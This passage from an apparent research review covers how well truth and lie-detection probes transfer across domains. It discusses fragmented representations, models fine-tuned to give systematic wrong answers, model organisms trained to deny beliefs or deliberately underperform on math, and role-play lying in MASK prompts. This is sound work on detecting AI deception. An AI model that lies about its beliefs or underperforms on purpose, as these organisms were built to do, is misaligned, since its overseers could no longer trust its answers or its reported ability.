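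PubmedQA also has a possible cue, because some answers were a bare "yes" or "no" and these scored low on the automatic measure. A fresh probe could gain accuracy by detecting them, though Stacey and colleagues found that separating them from longer answers wasn't enough for good performance.

Differences in evaluation make it hard to compare earlier claims about robustness. Stacey and colleagues found that no two of the papers they surveyed used the same combination of OOD datasets, and 54% tested only one kind of shift. They recommend that researchers:

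- Test both small shifts, such as leaving one dataset out of training, and large ones, such as training on a different task.
- Reuse test sets from earlier work instead of creating new ones for each paper.
- Include both short and long answers.
- Compare new probes with a score based on output probabilities and a small neural network on middle-layer activations.
- Report the settings in which a method fails.

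These steps would make it easier to compare failures, but wouldn't necessarily explain them. As Stacey and colleagues acknowledge, changing the task usually also changes the length, subject and difficulty of the answers. Researchers would have to vary these one at a time to identify a cause.

### How much any probe could recover

A fresh probe can score lower on altered text because the text contains less information. Suppose typos make the key word unrecoverable in 40% of statements. The best possible reader judges the other 60% correctly and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 80%. A drop in a fresh probe's accuracy from 95% to 77% would not by itself show that the model encodes truth less well, because the probe achieves 90% of the possible improvement over chance in both cases (45 of 50 points before the typos and 27 of 30 after).

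*How High Is 0.6?* turns this idea into a general correction. Its score is

U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where R² is the share of the variance in a quantity that the probe predicts. The floor is the best R² that anyone could achieve from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best R² from the whole input.

The researcher tested the correction on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. In each example, the studies estimate a common effect μ, and study i reports an estimate xᵢ with a known sampling variance σᵢ². The studies' true effects also differ from one another, with a variance τ² that the model never receives. To estimate μ well, the model should weight each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so it has to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates. The researcher probed the activations for τ² and for the logarithm of the total weight,

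log S₁ = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

Here the floor for log S₁ is the best prediction from the sampling variances alone. The sampling variances were much larger in the shifted data, and their median share of the total variance rose from 0.31 to 0.71. The model's prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold, and the probe scores fell. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| | log S₁, original data | log S₁, shifted data | τ², original data | τ², shifted data |
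|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For log S₁, the corrected score is (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the shift and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it. The activations therefore captured about the same share of the available information. The raw scores fell mainly because the noisier studies contained less information about τ², which lowered the ceiling.

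Even so, the shift raised the model's error relative to that of an ideal estimator that knows τ². The model's error was within 3% of the ideal estimator's on the original data, but 2.1 to 2.6 times as high on the shifted data. No model could fully match that estimator without knowing τ², but part of the gap may come from poor use of information that the activations still contain.

The researcher could calculate the ceiling because the data came from a known formula. The best prediction averages over every value of τ² that could have produced the reported estimates, weighting each by its probability. No such formula exists for how well an ideal reader could judge a misspelled statement about a city. When applying the correction to published truth probes, the researcher set the ceiling to its maximum of 1. In the typo example, that choice would count information missing from the text as a failure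 of the model. A ceiling that is too low makes the model look better than it is. For altered statements, the accuracy of careful human readers would give at least a rough estimate of the ceiling.

The floor is easier to estimate, and it helps detect cues in the target. The researcher trained classifiers on the words and characters of Marks and Tegmark's statements. Their accuracy was near chance on most datasets but between 0.97 and 0.99 on comparisons of numbers, where the wording determines the answer. A fresh probe can exploit any cue in the target, so its success on those comparisons is poor evidence that the model represents their truth. A transferred probe can use only cues that the two datasets share. The text classifier trained on comparisons fell to 0.49 accuracy on Spanish vocabulary, while the published probes reached 0.97.

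A text-only baseline can't detect cues that arise inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) reports that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its output is true. False outputs with no basis in the model's knowledge formed distinct clusters, but those that came from misleading learned associations largely overlapped with true outputs, and standard detectors failed on them. If most errors in a target dataset have no basis in the model's knowledge, a fresh probe could score well by detecting recall and still miss false answers that come from learned associations.

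## Measuring fragmentation with matched pairs and controlled training

A fresh probe can show that the concept is still readable in a new domain, but not that the model encodes it the same way there. To compare the encodings more directly, the researcher collects pairs of examples that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept, and subtracts one activation in each pair from the other. If the model has a single concept direction, the average of these displacements in one domain should line up with the displacements in another. If it has separate encodings, as in toy world B, the displacements line up within each domain but not across domains.

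*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) does this for vision models, which turn an image into a vector. Images suit the question because one concept can look completely different in two domains. For example, a handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share almost no visual features.

### Direction consistency

Two real images never differ in only one respect. A handwritten 2 and 3 will also differ in slant and stroke width. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore matched images approximately. Within one domain, they took n images with one value of the concept and n with another, and paired them to minimize the total distance between paired vectors. This assumes that images with nearby vectors are similar in everything except the concept.

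Let Δₖ be the displacement from the first image to the second in pair k, and let v₋ₖ be the average of all the other displacements in that domain. The within-domain direction consistency of domain S is

DC(S) = (1/n) Σ cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ).

Leaving pair k out of the average ensures that no pair contributes to the direction it is compared with. For two domains S and T, the cross-domain version is

DC(S, T) = (1/n) Σ cos(Δₖ, v_S),

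where v_S is the average displacement in S and the sum is over the pairs in T. Both measures are 1 if all the displacements point the same way and about 0 if they have nothing in common.

As a baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues replaced the pairs in T with random pairs of images from all the domains. They used a t-test to check whether the matched pairs had a higher average cosine than the random ones. With m domains there are m² tests for each concept and model, so they required p < 0.05/m². The fragmentation score is the share of the m(m − 1) cross-domain tests that fail. A score of 0 means every domain's direction does better than the baseline in every other domain, and a score of 1 means no direction does so in any other domain.

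### Results for 46 vision models

The 46 models included some trained on labelled images, some on images alone, and some, such as CLIP, trained to match images with captions. Seven of the ten concepts were attributes such as cleanliness, with domains such as carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms. The domains for the change from two to three were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-generated spheres, and the domains for age were faces and hands.

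Within domains, 99.1% of the tests were above the baseline. Across domains, 52.2% were. The table gives six of the ten concepts.

| Change | Images per class in each domain | Within-domain tests above baseline | Cross-domain tests above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | about 151 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 74 | 100% | 94.6% |
| Two to three | 100 | 100% | 46.9% |
| Foggy to sunny | 30 | 99.6% | 85.5% |
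| Clean to dirty | 30 | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 30 | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues point out that some concepts have the same visual signs across domains. Wrinkles indicate age in both faces and hands, and a horse has the same shape in a photo and a sketch. But the digit 3 and three fingers have no such visual sign in common.

The models also differed widely. For the change from two to three, a vision transformer trained on labelled images failed 8 of the 12 cross-domain tests, a fragmentation score of 0.67, while CLIP scored 0. For cleanliness, the vision transformer scored 0.92 and CLIP scored 0.08. Models that were more consistent within domains also tended to be more consistent across them, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.89 depending on the concept. Sonthalia and colleagues see this as a sign that domain-specific representations gradually converge on a shared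 one, although they don't claim that one kind of consistency causes the other.

### Significance, sample size and noise

An alignment can exceed the baseline and still be small. CLIP's 12 cross-domain cosines for the change from two to three range from 0.08 to 0.29 and average 0.19, compared with 0.66 within domains. So a fragmentation score of 0 doesn't mean CLIP has a single direction for this change. In the model that scored 0.67, the four cosines that passed the test were only 0.03 to 0.05.

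Such small alignments are more likely to pass with more images. Suppose the matched pairs have an average cosine 0.05 above the baseline, individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are as many random pairs as matched ones. With four domains, the test would detect the alignment about 80% of the time with 100 matched pairs and about 20% of the time with 30. With ten domains and 30 matched pairs, the stricter threshold would reduce the detection rate to less than 10%. The same model could therefore look more fragmented just because the researcher had fewer images or more domains.

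About nine-tenths of the cross-domain tests came from the seven attributes with 30 images per class, so the 52.2% figure might be considerably higher with more data. But sample size can't explain all the differences. The change from two to three had more images than age did and far fewer successful tests, and the comparison between CLIP and the other transformer used the same images. The 52.2% figure also gives more weight to concepts with more domains. If each of the ten concepts counts equally, the average is 67%.

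The correlation between the two kinds of consistency could be partly due to noise. Suppose the average displacements in two domains have a cosine of 0.3. If individual pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with their own domain's average displacement, they will have about 0.15 with the other domain's. If the pairs are less noisy, so that their average cosine with their own domain's displacement is 0.8, their cosine with the other domain's rises to about 0.24, even though the angle between the two average displacements is the same.

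Dividing the cross-domain score by the tested domain's within-domain score removes most of this effect. For the change from two to three, the ratio averages about 0.29 in CLIP and is at most 0.11 in the successful tests of the transformer trained on labels. Noise therefore doesn't explain the difference between these two models, but it may explain some of the trend across all 46 models.

### Cues within a single domain

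Matching the images doesn't keep cues out of the concept direction. Each image belongs to exactly one pair, so the average displacement equals the mean vector of the second class minus that of the first, however the researcher pairs them. For example, if the first class is at 1 and 2 and the second at 5 and 7, the displacements are 4 and 5 with one pairing and 6 and 3 with the other, and both average 4.5. The direction is therefore a difference-of-means probe, and it includes every feature that differs on average between the two classes in that domain.

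In handwritten digits, one such feature is stroke shape. A 2 ends in a flat line and a 3 in a curve, so a network with no representation of number would still have a consistent direction from one to the other, just as it would for two letters. The random baseline can't rule this out, because stroke shape also separates the matched pairs from random ones. When the digit direction fails to transfer to fingers, the model may have two encodings of number, or it may have only a stroke direction in one domain and a finger direction in the other.

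It may also have a shared number direction that the cues obscure. The cosine between two domains' directions is then 1/(1 + k²), as with probes trained on separate tasks, where k is the weight of each domain's cue relative to the concept. The cosine is 0.28 for k = 1.6 and 0.1 for k = 3, close to the ratios for CLIP and the transformer trained on labels. Partly overlapping encodings could give the same values.

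A shared cue can also produce alignment. For example, three dots or spheres usually cover more of an image than two. In a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, the directions for dots and spheres aligned with each other (cosines of 0.30 and 0.34) but not with those for fingers or digits. The same model's direction for dirty kitchens had a cosine of 0.57 with pairs of clean and dirty rooms, against 0.25 for CLIP. It seems unlikely that reconstructing pixels gave this model the more abstract idea of dirt, and clutter or lighting would be a simpler explanation.

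Researchers could reduce these problems by varying the cues within each domain to make a crossed dataset. For example, they could keep the total area of the dots constant, or write the numbers in several scripts so that no single stroke shape goes with 3.

### Representations of word relations in language models

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) shows how much the answer can depend on which part of the model researchers examine. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 models prompts that illustrate a relation, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and then ask for the next answer. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that most help the model answer correctly.

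For open-ended prompts, function vectors clustered by relation, even across languages. Those from multiple-choice prompts clustered together regardless of the relation, in a subspace orthogonal to that of the open-ended prompts. The function vectors mix the relation with the form of the answer, because the researchers selected these heads for their effect on the answer, and the answer to a multiple-choice prompt is a letter rather than a word. The separation between the two formats is therefore weaker evidence of fragmentation than it appears.

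Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same. Three such heads gave "concept vectors" for antonyms and categories, with an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The researchers found no such heads for "previous" and "next", although the larger model was 98% accurate on sequences such as the days of the week. They acknowledge that the model might encode those two concepts nonlinearly.

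Heads selected for consistency will show some consistency because of the selection itself, so testing their effect on the model's output is more informative. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), which covers seven relations and four models, describes such a test. One prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation and then gave the word "salty". Before the intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The researchers then added function and concept vectors for the antonym relation, taken from three kinds of prompt.

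| Source of the vector | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The concept vector made the same English word more likely regardless of the vector's source, so the model has a representation of "antonym" that works across formats. The heads that carry it are mostly different from those that carry the function vectors. In all four models, the five highest-ranked heads of each kind did not overlap. However, concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so the model may need the function-vector heads to start the task.

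*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found a similar dependence on context by searching for the direction that most promotes a concept at each point in a text. In most of the models, directions from different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and they kept only 10% to 40% of their alignment when transferred. But the best direction for changing a model's output could depend on the context even if the direction that encodes the concept did not.

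### Training on several versions of the same text

All these studies examine finished models, whose training data may have contained unknown cues and links between domains. Controlled training avoids much of this uncertainty. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained language models on several domains that they knew had the same content.

They made c copies of the vocabulary. If V is the number of tokens and token t stands for "apple" in the first copy, then t + V stands for "apple" in the second, t + 2V in the third, and so on. They divided a large collection of English web text equally among the copies. The copies of each word started with unrelated random vectors, so the model could learn that they had the same meaning only from how they were used.

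The models learned more slowly when trained on more versions. A 42-million-parameter model trained on eight versions took 5.0 times as many steps to reach a given prediction error as a model trained on one. If the model learned each version separately, we would expect about eight times as many steps, ignoring capacity limits. The final error also increased with the number of versions, in models with up to about a billion parameters.

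Howe and Wingate avoided this inefficiency by starting all the copies of a word with the same vector. The model then learned as efficiently as it did with one version, even though training could have moved the copies apart. So a shared solution exists, but ordinary training didn't reach it from a random start.

They tried to help the models find it by including translations, in which the same text appears in two versions. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but this reduced the error on ordinary text only when there were eight versions. In that case, the error fell sharply once translations made up a large enough share of the training data, somewhere between a quarter and a half for the model with a billion parameters. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the required number of versions to six.

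Training the model to give the same text similar activations in different versions had a similar threshold. It removed more than 80% of the extra error with six or eight versions, about 26% with four, and none with two. Howe and Wingate call this a phase transition and have no definite explanation. Perhaps more separate copies take up more capacity, so the model gains more by merging them.

The translation result shows that behavioral evidence can mislead, because a model can convert one form of a text into another without sharing much of what it has learned between them. Howe and Wingate found similar evidence in a more natural experiment. They trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. Recall in the biography format was 83.8% after training on biographies alone and 18.8% after training on both formats. Giving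 each format its own vocabulary raised recall after training on both to 51.5%. If the models had stored each fact once for both formats, adding the questions should not have hurt recall so much.

The experiment with copied vocabularies is stronger evidence of separate representations than a failed probe. Every version has the same statistics, so any cue in one is equally useful in the others, and a cue that works in only one domain can't have caused the extra error. Howe and Wingate could also compare each model with one trained on a single version, and they showed that a shared solution was possible.

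But they measured prediction error, not whether probes transfer. They also measured the cosine between activations for the same text in different versions, which was an unreliable guide. With six versions, weight decay greatly reduced the error without clearly raising the cosine. It would also be useful to train a probe on one version and test it on another, because the researcher would know that the content was the same. The set-up is an extreme case, since natural domains usually share at least some words, and most of the results come from a single training run with small models.

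### Fractured representations as a possible cause

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, a general explanation of why networks might learn separate representations. A representation is fractured if a network has several disconnected mechanisms for the same concept and uses them in different contexts. It is entangled if changing one thing, such as hair color in an image, also changes something unrelated, such as the leaves in the background.

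Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one image by converting a pixel's coordinates into a color. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. One of these networks draws a nearly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error.

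The two networks produce practically identical images but differ internally. The neurons' activation patterns are symmetric from an early layer in the Picbreeder network, whereas symmetry appears only at the output of the trained network. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open and close the skull's mouth, while changes to the trained network distort the image.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning is an important cause of fragmentation. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Predicting text about calculus requires some arithmetic, and the model has to do it before it has learned arithmetic well, so it might develop a separate version of arithmetic for calculus.

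Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is more tentative. In all three trials of each problem, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten, not nine, as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They attribute the difference to separate counting mechanisms, but a single mechanism that received the wrong numbers for the birds would make the same error. GPT-4 did not make this error, though they note that better coverage in the training data could hide a fractured representation.

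Howe and Wingate's results are compatible with the order of training having an effect. When they trained a model on one version of the text and then added copies of its vocabulary, the model recovered its earlier performance within 2% of the original number of steps. However, they also copied the learned word vectors, so the model already had information about which words corresponded. To isolate the effect of order, they would have to add the new versions with random vectors.

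Later work has tested parts of the hypothesis on small tasks. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built networks by hand to compute the absolute value |x|, with a single weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly retrained these networks to change the slope and change it back, using only positive inputs. Afterwards, the networks were more accurate on negative inputs than ordinarily trained networks retrained the same way. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a training penalty that favors regular patterns of activation. With it, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 in about one-twelfth as many steps. This shows that a training penalty can improve learning by gradient descent in at least one simple case, but neither study tested whether probes transfer.

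Even if the hypothesis is right, a fractured computation doesn't have to produce a fragmented encoding. A model could classify scientific and historical statements with separate mechanisms that both write their results along the same direction. A probe on a later layer would then transfer perfectly. For example, the trained skull network computes the two halves of the image separately but expresses the colors of both through the same outputs.

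## Whether the new items are instances of the same concept

The tests described so far all compare a probe's scores with labels in the new domain and assume those labels are right. But a researcher might label a response as a lie when the model was mistaken, was playing a role or had come to believe what it said. A probe that gives such a response a low score may be correct.

Suppose a probe separates real lies from honest answers perfectly. A fraction f of the labelled lies aren't lies, and they get the same scores as honest answers. Then

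AUROC = (1 − f) · 1 + f · ½ = 1 − f/2.

If half of the labelled lies are really role-play, the AUROC is 0.75. The source probe in toy world A has the same AUROC because of a spurious cue. Retraining on the target labels wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the new probe could learn to detect both role-play and lies. Wrong labels can therefore produce the same failed transfer and successful retraining as a spurious cue or a fragmented concept.

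### Why reliable examples of deception are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

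Some misleading behavior is only a learned response. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea what its owner will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably similar. Smith and colleagues see no obvious reason why such reflexes should share much internally with deliberate deception, so a probe that detects one could miss the other without being faulty. To tell a reflex from deliberate deception, researchers would have to change what the model knows about the other person and see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

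One of their case studies is a role-play prompt from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure. This contradicts the facts in the prompt, so MASK would count the answer as dishonest. But Gemini wrote it as a scene from a story, in which the agent snaps to attention and hides his nerves.

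Smith and colleagues also asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in ordinary use. All except Gemma rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When they asked Gemini to guess the prompt writer's job, it often guessed AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that these questions could themselves have led Gemini to treat the prompts as suspicious.

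Another case study suggests that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. With the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that Gemini had probably accepted the Qwen prompt as information about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie, and a good lie detector should give it a low score.

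Gemini might instead have been obeying the system prompt. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because the effect disappeared when they told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. This is some evidence for their view, but it isn't conclusive, because "pretend" also implies that the act can end.

These problems affect some of the transfer results. In the insider-trading scenario that Yoo and Skapars used as a target, the model is instructed to act as a trading bot called Alpha. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a character. Von Klinski and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting role-play as lying from the start. But if a character's prompt changed what the model believed, the output of a probe for its current beliefs would not match their labels.

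### Possible workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find each useful but insufficient:

- Researchers could try to detect any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts.
- They could take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A plan to deceive is usually unmistakable there. But deception that the model doesn't put into words would count as honest, so this method can't show whether a detector would catch it.
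- They could train a known belief into a model, for example with invented documents that treat it as fact. This sometimes fails, especially with implausible beliefs, and checking whether it worked raises the original problem again. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking.
- They could study models that act as agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. However, natural behavior has many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.
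- They could hope that detectors trained on simple cases will also work on strategic deception. That may turn out to be true, but nobody can demonstrate it without labelled examples of strategic deception.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

It is easier to test whether a probe follows the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, because this doesn't require labels for intentions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 12 + 13 = 35 true and 12 + 13 = 25 false.

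As in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model gives. Mallen and colleagues tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two answers often differ, and computed the share of the performance gap that each probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, but scored against the correct answers. A value near 0 means the probe does no better than one trained to predict Bob's answers, and a value of 1 means it does as well as a probe can on Alice's prompts.

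The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79, where the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87.

The result depended on the layer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at its best layer. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes matched Bob's wrong answers. The correct answer could still be decoded there. In the final layer, a fresh probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The probes that failed in later layers therefore seem to have relied on a cue, the answer the model was about to give.

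The design is informative because the researcher knows both the correct answer and the rule that produces the wrong one, and can see which one a probe's output matches. But the fine-tuning may have made the task easier. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which makes a small adjustment to a model's weights. That adjustment may have left the original computation of the correct answer intact and changed only how the model responds to Bob's name.

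Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, reduced the recovery from 0.68 to 0.57 for difference-of-means probes, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 on average across all methods. A model that learned its errors throughout its training might differ more. By Smith and colleagues' standards, a wrong answer triggered by the name Bob is probably a reflex, so the quirky models test truth probes but not deception probes.

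### Models that reveal the belief in their reasoning

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build models that say something false while believing the opposite. They first surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any such training, it reported having traits such as inventing citations in response to 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

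Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms, models given a problematic trait on purpose so that researchers can study it. They started from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. Some organisms assume the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately make mistakes on math questions in English.

They discarded every response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. This reasoning might have merely imitated the examples they had trained the organisms on, so they also checked whether two of the beliefs affected new tasks. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where the correct form of "I was very pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of such tasks for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. On 94% of new math questions, the math organisms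 reasoned about underperforming.

Cooney and colleagues then tested three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The Apollo probe learns from statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it has just lied. The third uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions. They trained each detector on prompted lies, separately for every organism. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared.

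| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's performance fell less than the balanced accuracies suggest. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary responses. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold for an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so the choice of threshold could account for roughly half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52. The two probes did equally well on the trained lies when measured by AUROC.

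A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly an artefact, because they had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They add that any such test involves a circularity, since proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test set therefore excludes lies that no existing method can detect.

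To see whether fine-tuning had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues put the gender instructions in the system prompt of a Qwen model without that fine-tuning. The Apollo probe's AUROC was only 0.68, so it generalized poorly to this kind of lie even when the lie was prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.90, and Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower score on the trained model organisms to fine-tuning.

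Fine-tuning could have caused this by making the organisms encode a trained denial along a different direction from an ordinary lie, which would be fragmentation. It could also have taught them the denial as a policy, without their representing it as a lie. In that case the label is wrong, even though the belief about gender is real.

The probe may also have relied on a spurious cue. It learned from conversations in which a system prompt instructed the model to lie, and only the prompted version of the gender test contained such an instruction. But the cue would have to be subtle, because the honest control questions in that version had the same system prompt. The organisms' reasoning also restated the policy of denial, so the two versions were partly alike in this respect.

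A belief trained into a model for a test may be encoded differently from an ordinary one. A model would normally infer a user's gender from something the user wrote, but these organisms assume a gender whatever the user writes. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their training imitates a model following a system prompt, and that lies acquired in other ways could have different internal representations. A probe could therefore fail on the organisms but work on lies that arise naturally, or the reverse.

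### When several directions amount to one concept

Even with correct labels, a model might encode truth along several directions, and it isn't obvious whether that amounts to one concept or several. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, developed criteria for this kind of question after showing that existing truth probes failed on negated statements. They propose that an internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four standards:

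- Accuracy: what the researcher reads from it is mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent, don't change when a statement is rephrased, and extend to combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model uses it as a belief when determining what to output.

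No single standard is enough. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" and "true and easy to verify online" apply to the same statements, so accuracy can't tell the two concepts apart. Coherence doesn't rule out such alternatives either, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for the simple form of coherence used in CCS.

Fragmentation violates the standard of uniformity, which comes in degrees. These range from a single direction that represents truth for every sentence to no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in between. They say that a direction whose sign flips between subjects requires two methods of reading. In LLaMA-2-13B, the comparisons "larger than" and "smaller than" separate in opposite directions, so they would count against uniformity.

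However, the degree of uniformity also depends on the methods available. For example, probes tend to read the truth of logically complex sentences better from later layers. If researchers had a rule that predicted the right layer from the sentence, they could treat the rule and the probes together as one method. A representation that looks fragmented when read with a linear probe at a fixed layer could be highly uniform under this combined method.

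This flexibility needs a limit. In world B, reading the concept from the first coordinate in the source and the second in the target is always right, but this rule is really two separate probes and a switch between them. Herrmann and Levinstein value uniformity because it would let researchers read beliefs in domains where they have no labels. By that standard, a rule should count only if it gives the right direction in a new domain before anyone has trained a probe there.

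Another view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Smith and colleagues follow. He holds that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as having that belief, even if it has no explicit internal representation of it. Applied to directions, this suggests that a family of them could count as one concept if the model used them all in the same way.

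A concept might not even correspond to a family of directions. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, although each may arise separately from the program's search, with no internal feature for "discovered attack". If deception worked like this in a language model, the concept would still describe the model's behavior, but there might be no internal feature for a probe to detect.

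The two views often agree. Suppose the model's later layers in world B add the two coordinates to determine the answer. The model then uses both directions in the same way, and the probe (1, 1) works in both domains. The views disagree if the later layers use the first coordinate only for source inputs and the second only for target inputs. Both coordinates then have the same role, but a probe needs the domain as an extra input. Steering could distinguish the two cases, because adding (0, 1) to a source activation would change the answer only if the model adds the coordinates.

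Fitting several directions to a concept doesn't show how the model uses them. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, describes alternatives to the usual assumption that each concept has one direction, such as a circle for the days of the week. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, represent each concept as a graded collection of directions. The benefit of the extra directions depends on whether the concept is contrasted with its opposite or with its absence. Such a collection could include directions for spurious cues as well as for the concept, since both contribute to the variation in the activations.

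"Used in the same way" must also mean more than having the same effect on an answer. A direction that makes "Yes" more likely could do so in every domain without representing truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs would help both a deceptive system and a truthful one, though their outputs would differ.

This suggests a stricter test than the existing steering results, which showed small effects on one set of factual questions. Researchers could steer a model once when the task is to answer correctly and once when the task is to answer wrongly. If the direction represents truth, moving a false statement's activation towards "true" should make the model more likely to call the statement true in the first task and false in the second. A direction for "Yes" would push the answer the same way in both tasks.
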